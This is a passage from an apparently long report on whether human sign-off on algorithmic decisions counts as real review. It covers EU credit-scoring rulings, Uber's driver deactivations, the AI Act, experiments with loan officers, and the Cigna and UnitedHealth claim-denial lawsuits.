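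The Court also had a practical reason. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the automated logic to OQ, and the lender generally could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

Oddly, SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its clients behave. The score may not be a decision if lenders weigh it against other evidence, but SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions if they follow it mechanically. A scoring company therefore has good reason to require its clients to review applications properly, and to want proof that they do.

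The plumber's case is different because his bank runs the model itself instead of relying on an outside agency's score. The bank determines how to use his data, and the AI company usually just processes it on the bank's behalf. The issue is therefore whether the loan officer's click takes the bank's own decision outside Article 22. But a firm that used a rented model to score applicants for many lenders would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. It could not safely rely on calling its product a summary, because the Court refused to treat an influential score as a mere preparatory act. Anthropic's exemption for internal summaries is more generous than the Court's approach.

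### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. According to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, the contract would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian court had found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The remaining dispute was over what that information must contain.

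The CJEU held in February 2025 that she could ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to let the person understand and challenge the decision. Handing over a formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. For the plumber, the explanation might be that the model would have recommended approval if two of the four empty months had shown normal income, so he would know that the hospital letter matters.

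Companies can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company making this claim must show the protected material to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

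This right creates an awkward incentive because it applies mainly to automated decisions. A bank whose officers actually review each file may owe the plumber less explanation than one whose officers simply follow the score.

### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review more directly on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, when it ruled in several cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, described in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions.

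Uber replied that people had been involved. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it, finding that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that the court found Uber had wrongly rejected three drivers' information requests, but that the evidence was insufficient for a fourth.

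According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned, among other things, a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile that the company kept for each driver. The court counted calculating fraud scores among the automated decisions, along with assigning rides and setting prices. So it too treated producing a score as a decision, even though someone else might later act on it.

Uber's driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022 also led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions as well as permanent bans, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should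 have reviewed these decisions first.

Uber disputes the findings and has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet. In Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. A lender might adapt the argument about brief suspensions, claiming that an automatic refusal does little harm if the applicant can get a person to reconsider it within a day.

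### How courts recognise real review

Courts and regulators look mainly at the reviewer's power, competence and evidence, and at how often the final decision follows the machine's output. BDK Advokati conclude from the Uber case that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2017 guidelines summarised by Rijo, European regulators also reject token involvement and expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. This is more demanding than the lenient reading of Anthropic's "meaningfully".

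The GDPR makes the company responsible for demonstrating that it complies. A policy document that gives officers the power to overrule the model is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that they use that power.

How often reviewers follow the model is harder to interpret. The CJEU set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a careful reviewer may follow the score in almost all cases. If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer follows it in 95 percent of files. A reviewer who follows it more often than that must be missing some errors.

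The loan officer who spends ninety seconds per file and overruled the model twice last week would have handled 1,600 files if she did nothing else for forty hours. A model that is wrong 5 percent of the time would have made 80 errors in those files, and she corrected two at most. She has the authority and probably the competence to overrule the model, but she doesn't read the correspondence and follows the model in 99.9 percent of files. A court that applied the SCHUFA and Uber reasoning could well find that the model made the decision. The bank could reply that its model is much more accurate than that, but neither side could easily prove the error rate, because the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

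None of these tests requires a reviewer to catch a minimum share of the model's mistakes. A reviewer could have full authority, read every document and still miss most of the mistakes. Experiments with bank staff, rather than legal argument, would show whether this happens.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems for emergency patient triage. Article 14 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. A bank that builds its own lending software on a rented model may have these duties itself.

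Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months and tell people when they use it in decisions about them. The requirement for support could be important for reviewers, because a bank that cuts an officer's bonus for overruling the model too often would struggle to argue that it supports her. The logs may also help if they show how often officers depart from the recommendation.

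Neither article requires a person to approve every loan refusal. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required a similar review of each credit decision, but they did not. A credit manager who monitors the system on a dashboard might therefore satisfy the AI Act, but the refusals she never sees would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

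Article 86 would partly correct the awkward incentive over explanations, because it entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain harmful decisions even if those decisions aren't solely automated.

These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU approved an amendment that June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) report. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, Article 22 is the main EU rule on human review of a loan refusal.

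### Pending changes to Article 22 and German scoring law

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second omnibus law that would turn it from a prohibition with exceptions into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, a shift the campaign group EDRi (2026) criticised. The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a lender that calls an automated refusal "necessary" for a contract has to explain why a loan officer could not have decided instead. Under the proposal, automation would not be ruled out just because a person could also decide. Many lenders could then refuse applicants automatically and offer human review only on request.

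Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it appears to keep the Commission's point about the contract exception in a recital, which guides interpretation. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks can begin once Parliament has settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. According to Rijo, it has allowed most significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as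 health records.

In Germany, SCHUFA's position depends partly on Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates the use of credit scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Paragraph 31 could authorise automated scoring, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. In 2024, the German government proposed a new Paragraph 37a that would also cover producing scores, but the Bundestag did not pass the bill before the early election of February 2025. The next government may have revived the plan. Any national law that authorises automated scoring must at least let people obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result, but it need not require anyone to look at the score before the bank acts on it.

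## Bank staff reviewing AI loan recommendations: what experiments found

In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants for loans or jobs. Two-thirds of them had advice from an AI, which they were free to overrule. The legal tests for loans depend on whether a reviewer can overrule the model and does so. This experiment also measured whether overruling it led to better decisions.

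### The Joint Research Centre experiment

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant played a trust game, deciding how much they would return if a banker lent them 100 points (worth €4.30) and the loan grew to 300 points. They could keep everything, but on average they returned 108 points. They also added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes, which was the task human resources staff would be hiring for.

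The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" AI used each applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "discriminatory" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. In the lending task, the discriminatory AI classified 91.7 percent of applicants correctly and the fair AI 84.5 percent. Both figures may be too high because there were too few applicants to set some aside for a final test.

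Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. A comparison group of 460 people chose without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade on a five-step scale and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account. Each banker earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had given back, which gave them a reason to choose well.

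Participants made little use of the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap the researchers allowed, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice. The table shows how many points the applicants repaid on a 100-point loan.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
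| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without AI recommendations did about as well as chance, and those with them did no better. If they had always followed the discriminatory AI, they would have earned about 20 points per loan instead of 10. The hiring results were similar.

A reviewer who disagrees this often will catch many errors, but only because she changes so many outputs. Suppose the AI picks the better applicant in 80 of 100 pairs, and she follows it 55 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. Her catch rate and false reversal rate are then both 45 percent. She corrects 9 of the AI's 20 mistakes but reverses 36 of its 80 good choices, so the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 47.

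Real loan officers may do better than these participants, who chose between strangers on the basis of six characteristics, for a few euros. Repaying points in a game is also not much like repaying a bank. The researchers deliberately gave the participants and the AI the same information, so no participant could check further evidence, as the plumber's loan officer could by opening the hospital letter. The experiment therefore tested whether a second judgment on the same facts improves decisions, and in this case it did not.

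### The effect on discrimination

The researchers measured discrimination as the effect of gender or nationality on an applicant's chance of being chosen when other characteristics were equal. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise equal man about 54 percent of the time. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from a different country than their own. These figures combine bankers and human resources staff. The bankers alone showed no clear bias by gender or nationality, so the human resources staff seem to account for most of it.

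The fair AI removed the preference for women, and the team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against them. The full report describes this reversal mainly among male participants. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and it had a larger effect on Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without it. German participants were already biased against Italians, and the fair AI did not change this.

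The report gives the size of these shifts only in charts. But if participants chose women 54 percent of the time without AI and less than half the time with the discriminatory AI, that AI must have lowered women's chances of being chosen by more than four percentage points.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether even a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate. Someone who dislikes hiring women but judges applicants badly will sometimes overestimate a woman and hire her by mistake. An accurate AI would prevent such mistakes and let him discriminate more consistently. The researchers asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Participants tended to choose the kind they preferred, but this tendency was about as strong with either AI as without one.

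### Whether the two summaries conflict

The EU Policy Lab, the JRC unit that ran the study, has published two summaries that seem to disagree. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasizes that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, which might suggest that they followed both uncritically.

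The 2024 summary describes how much weight participants gave to the AI advice, and the 2025 summary compares two kinds of advice, so the two don't conflict. Participants gave little weight to either AI's advice, and the amount was about the same for both. The researchers had expected them to follow the fair AI more often. In their conference paper, they conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

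People largely ignored the advice, but it could still change who was chosen because the bias it acted on was also small. Strong advice moved choices about five points away from an even split, while the original preference for women was about four points. Even a slight influence can remove or reverse a bias of that size, and across thousands of loan applications it would affect many people.

### What participants said about their decisions

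The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them joined follow-up workshops. Interviewees generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some said they would follow company instructions even if they noticed that the AI favoured certain applicants. This matters for human review because the bias a reviewer is meant to catch may come from the bank's own policy.

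Interviewees also thought they were better than an AI at judging how an applicant's circumstances fit together. They wished they had information such as whether the applicant was married or what kind of housing they lived in, though such details can also lead to prejudice. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and the bankers in particular wanted to know whether earlier decisions had turned out well.

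Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, and the experiment's results suggest that what reviewers say about themselves may be unreliable. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs, although the researchers had told them it used gender and nationality. A bank will probably learn little by asking its loan officers whether they think critically about the model's advice.

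### Which cases reach a person in German consumer lending

Everyone in the JRC experiment could overrule the AI in every case, but bank staff often have much less freedom. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The study, led by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, drew on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included staff of SCHUFA and the German financial regulator.

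Customers apply for a loan online or at a branch. The bank's system combines an internal rating, based on income, spending and account history, with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA. It then applies rules set by the bank's management and displays the result as a traffic-light rating. The interviewees said these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the study shows how banks organise review but not how staff respond to a language model.

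| Light | System's recommendation | Who handles the case | What that person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve | Front-desk adviser | Normally nothing |
| Yellow | Undecided | Risk analyst | The whole decision, using further criteria |
| Red | Refuse | Front-desk adviser | Normally nothing, except by arranging special handling |

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) explains that front-desk advisers can see the credit score and other data but have no authority to decide when the system's result is clear. They mainly advise applicants and help them avoid mistakes on the form. The risk analyst who receives a yellow case is a full reviewer because she examines it individually and can approve or refuse it largely independently of the system.

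Staff do sometimes bypass a clear result. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave whose home loan was approved after a colleague suggested processing it manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Online forms often have no free-text field where applicants can explain such circumstances, so these exceptions depend on an adviser hearing the explanation and making the effort to act on it.

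Sending yellow results to an analyst is a sensible way to use analysts' limited time, but it catches only the cases the system marks as uncertain. The plumber's four months with almost no income could well produce a clear red, and his hospital letter would then never reach the analyst, who is best placed to use it. An adviser who passes on a red result she cannot change reviews it in name only, and the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the refusal is an automated decision.

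The study also shows that discretion can hurt applicants. One adviser thought a business customer's application looked fine, but a colleague in the credit department objected because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. Züger and colleagues also point out that staff whose bonuses depend on loan volume will probably take more risks than staff whose bonuses depend on accurate forecasts. Some staff overestimated their system or called it AI when it only applied fixed rules, which makes it harder for them to know when to doubt it.

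Most interviewees thought highly of human expertise in lending, but they were largely people who work in lending. Züger and colleagues did not compare the process with a fully automated one, so their study can't show whether the analysts' decisions are better than the system's.

### Human discretion in real lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with a company that supplies credit-scoring models to lenders, who use the scores in monthly credit decisions. The researchers added a slider to the company's platform that let a randomly chosen half of the lenders adjust scores using their own judgment. The other half continued without it.

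Discretion seems to have helped. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit line, late payments later fell more and customers placed larger orders. The journal version of the study, *Machine plus man* (2020), concerns trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. Such a lender may know a customer from years of orders, whereas the plumber's loan officer may be seeing him for the first time. Unlike reviewers with a duty to review every file, the lenders could also leave the slider alone when they had nothing to add, which probably keeps false reversals down. Lenders were randomly assigned the slider but chose which scores to change, so it is harder to tell how much each adjustment contributed.

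In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and co-authors found much less support for human judgment. Their randomised experiment at a large car lender compared loan decisions made by an algorithm with those made by the lender's human underwriters. The algorithm's loans made 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. If 10 percent of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the algorithm's would have.

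People and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the human underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This raises some doubt about the German traffic-light system, which sends people the cases that are difficult for the software. But a case can be difficult because it involves many factors or because an important fact is missing. An algorithm may be better at weighing many factors, while only a person can phone the applicant and ask about the four empty months. The German systems also use fixed rules, which may handle complexity less well than the car lender's algorithm did.

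Part of the human underwriters' disadvantage may have come from their incentives rather than their judgment. The gap was larger at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research in which loan officers had incentives to manipulate applicants' data to get loans approved. A reviewer with such an incentive may change an output for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

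The two results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and co-authors replaced human underwriting with an algorithm, while Costello and colleagues let people adjust a model's output with a slider. Human review is closer to adjusting the output, so the car-loan experiment doesn't show that a reviewer would have made the algorithm's decisions worse.

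*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with loan officers who make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, and found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning information that is hard to enter in a data field, such as an explanation for a temporary drop in cash flow. The plumber's hospital letter would be another example. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

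The lender relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and on both since then, according to slides for the study *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Comparing profits across these periods would mix the effect of human review with the effects of the pandemic and other economic changes. Comparing loans with more and less soft information within the combined period avoids most of that problem, although officers may gather more information about applicants who already look promising.

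How a bank instructs its officers may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, overruling the AI left both lender and borrower better off.

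The JRC's bankers disagreed with the AI without being encouraged to, but this did not improve their decisions. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Lu's officers were making real loan decisions, and critical evaluation led them to look at things the model had missed or misjudged. The JRC's participants could only re-examine the same six characteristics. If that is right, telling officers to be sceptical will help much less at a bank where they see only the recommendation and the data behind it.

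### Why a reviewer seldom learns that a refusal was wrong

Default rates and loan profits cover only the loans a lender made. If human underwriters or the algorithm wrongly refused many good applicants, their default rates would not show it. Every loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations also lacks evidence of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

| AI recommends | Loan officer | Result | What the bank learns later |
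|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Agrees | No loan | Nothing about repayment |
| Refusal | Overrules | Loan | Whether the applicant repays |
| Approval | Agrees | Loan | Whether the applicant repays |
| Approval | Overrules | No loan | Nothing about repayment |

Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid. The loan officer overrules it in 50 cases, and 30 of those borrowers repay while 20 default. She has approved 30 of the 100 applicants who would repay, a catch rate of 30 percent, and 20 of the 900 who would not, a false reversal rate of about 2 percent. The bank can't calculate either rate, because it sees the 30 repayments and 20 defaults but doesn't know how many of the 950 people she refused would have repaid. If that number were 10 instead of 70, her catch rate would be 75 percent, but the bank's records would be the same.

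This also gives the officer a distorted picture of her own work. The 20 defaults are loans she approved against the AI's advice, and her manager may well ask about them. The 70 good applicants she refused don't appear anywhere as mistakes. If she learns from what she sees, she will become more reluctant to overrule a refusal, even when overruling too rarely is the bigger problem. Züger and colleagues note that staff who fear serious consequences for individual errors may be less willing to go against the system's recommendation.

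Feedback on approved loans is better but still poor. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that outcomes arrive late and often depend on things unrelated to the decision. A borrower may default because he lost his job or repay because he inherited money, however carefully the officer assessed his application. By the time a five-year loan is repaid, the officer is unlikely to remember why she approved it.

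A bank that trains its next model on past loans has repayment records only for people it approved. If it wrongly refuses most self-employed applicants with a gap in their income, it collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. It might learn from a credit agency that a refused applicant repaid another lender, but that loan may have been smaller or had a guarantor.

The JRC researchers could compare chosen and rejected applicants because all 528 had decided how much they would repay before any banker chose between them. To make the same comparison, a real bank would have to lend to some of the people it intended to refuse, about nine in ten of whom would default in the example above.

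## Cigna and UnitedHealth: doctors' sign-off on health insurance denials

American health insurers get some of the evidence that banks lack, because patients can appeal a refused claim and someone then has to review it again. Members of two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, are suing over denials in which they say software replaced a doctor. Both insurers used their own systems, so neither case depends on an AI company's usage policy. The members say the promise of human review was in their insurance policies, so unlike the plumber, they are parties to the contract that contains it. Neither case has reached trial.

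### How PxDx denied claims in batches

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", handles requests for payment. According to *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), the software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures Cigna considers acceptable for it and flags mismatches. Company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors saw no patient records and used no medical judgment. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

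ProPublica, the news organisation that published the investigation, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets cited by ProPublica. The doctors worked in batches, so they didn't necessarily look at each claim for that long. At that average, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. The clicking alone would have taken about 17 hours at the former doctor's pace, so the average presumably includes slower doctors or some other work. The same denials would have taken 7,500 hours at the ninety seconds per file that the plumber's loan officer spends.

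Cigna disputes this account. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". In its answer to the members' complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company says publicly that PxDx is simple code matching, not AI.

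Cigna is probably right that comparing codes with a list isn't AI, though it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Its better argument would be that a fixed list leaves little to decide about each claim, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules.

A diagnosis code may not show why a doctor ordered a test, which weakens that argument. According to the members' complaint, Cigna's coverage policy accepts a transvaginal ultrasound for a woman at increased risk of ovarian cancer. Her medical file would probably mention the risk, but the code on the claim might not. A reviewer who never opens the file can't correct that kind of error, however good the list is.

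### A medical director who "pushes the button"

The lawsuit against Cigna began in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) set out which parts could continue. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

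The members say Cigna's policies promise that a medical director will determine whether care is medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the policy's plain language, even under the standard most favourable to the insurer. His ruling interprets the promise and doesn't depend on whether PxDx counts as AI. The members allege that Cigna's doctors did nothing more than push the button, but this has not been proven.

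The judge also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, whose claim was for a transvaginal ultrasound. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that there were no such letters for these three. The judge accepted this because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

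| Claim against Cigna | What the members argue | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of benefits | Cigna should have paid for the care | Dismissed for all six, who had not identified policy terms that covered their care |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Cigna broke its promise that a medical director would decide | Continues for three |
| Unfair competition | Cigna broke a California law that only a doctor or other licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary | Continues for two; the third sued too late |

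Both surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the members could win without proving that it owed them money for treatment. The judge confirmed that they can seek an injunction on the fiduciary claim, which could force Cigna to change how it reviews insurance claims.

By August 2026 Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch were the only named plaintiffs left, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

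### What nH Predict estimates

The UnitedHealth dispute concerns people who need care after a hospital stay, such as therapy in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, entered the hospital in May 2022, and his medical records show a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services he received after it denied further coverage, but denies wrongdoing.

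Lokken belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict. According to the complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the tool compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need.

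Such an estimate can help a nurse plan when a patient will go home. But even an accurate estimate is only an average for similar patients. If the average stay is 20 days, some patients will be ready to leave after 12 and others will need 35. An insurer that stops paying on day 20 will cut off many people who still need care.

The members allege that UnitedHealth did use the tool this way, applying "rigid criteria" that employees had to follow under threat of dismissal, whatever the treating doctor recommended. The news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth wanted its staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which is a margin of less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. If this is true, a reviewer could read the whole file, disagree with the prediction and still feel unable to act on that disagreement. Her review would be nominal because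 she lacked the freedom to decide, whereas the doctors at Cigna had the authority but allegedly denied claims in batches without looking at the files.

In 2024 UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict", according to the Minnesota court. It now says only that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, calls nH Predict a care-support tool and maintains that qualified doctors determine medical necessity.

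The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth's services and its prediction tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because the company adopted both together, the increase doesn't show which was responsible. It also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

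### Why a 90 percent reversal rate is not an error rate

The members allege that more than 90 percent of claim denials, and more than 80 percent of denials of advance approval, are reversed when patients appeal. In September 2026, a social media post described this as an AI "with a 90% error rate", according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). That is a misreading, because a reversal rate counts only the denials that someone appealed.

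Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of them, and 90 appeals succeed. The insurer has reversed 90 percent of the appealed denials but only 9 percent of all denials. Nobody has re-examined the other 900. The true error rate is 9 percent if all of those were correct and 99 percent if all were wrong. It is probably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some with equally strong cases are too ill or tired to.

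A reversal doesn't prove that the denial was a mistake either. A denial that was reasonable on the original file may be reversed because a doctor sent new records with the appeal. The members also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims in the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals are legal tactics and are weak evidence about the original decision. UnitedHealth also says the 90 percent figure appears to cover Medicare Advantage plans across the market, not just its own.

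The same problem affects a figure about Cigna. In a letter to the company, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited data showing that about 80 percent of certain denials of advance approval were overturned. PxDx, however, denied payment for care that patients had already received, and Rodgers wrote that the numbers would be worrying "if" they were illustrative of Cigna's commercial plans. Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal, which would make appeals an especially poor guide to PxDx's errors.

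Even so, a reversal rate this high would be a warning sign, because appeals would probably overturn fewer denials if the review before denial worked well. An insurer could learn much more by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

### UnitedHealth's promise and what it was worth

In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed five of the members' seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on those matters. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith to proceed.

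Both claims depend on a sentence in UnitedHealth's policy documents stating that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. The court could decide whether the company had done this without applying state rules on how a Medicare plan must operate. If the documents had not described who decides, the members might have had no claim left.

UnitedHealth's promise is looser than the one the members attribute to Cigna because it mentions clinical staff as well as physicians. UnitedHealth might argue that a nurse who ends coverage on the predicted day is clinical staff making a decision. But Judge Drozd's reasoning in California suggests that someone who only passes on a computer's answer hasn't made a decision, though his ruling doesn't bind the Minnesota court.

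In March 2026 the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also hand over records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend post-acute care, including medical directors. Those records could be the most useful evidence in the case, because they may show what happened to employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth does not have to reveal the tool's source code or data.

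The members' main theory of damages, an unusual one, is that they overpaid for their insurance because their premiums paid for a human claims review that they did not receive (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). If the promised review accounted for $5 of a $100 monthly premium, a member would have lost $5 a month even if the denial was medically correct. On this theory, human review has value in itself, and the members do not have to prove that thousands of individual denials were wrong.

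UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. Under this doctrine, courts generally don't second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The members objected that the company had raised the defence more than a year late, but on 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge allowed it, without deciding whether it will succeed, and gave the members until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists a third lawsuit, *Barrows v. Humana*.

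### State and federal rules on denials

Lawmakers have since written rules that address software more directly. All of them concern denials or other adverse decisions, so insurers may generally still approve care automatically. Anthropic's policy similarly allows some wholly favourable decisions to be automated.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
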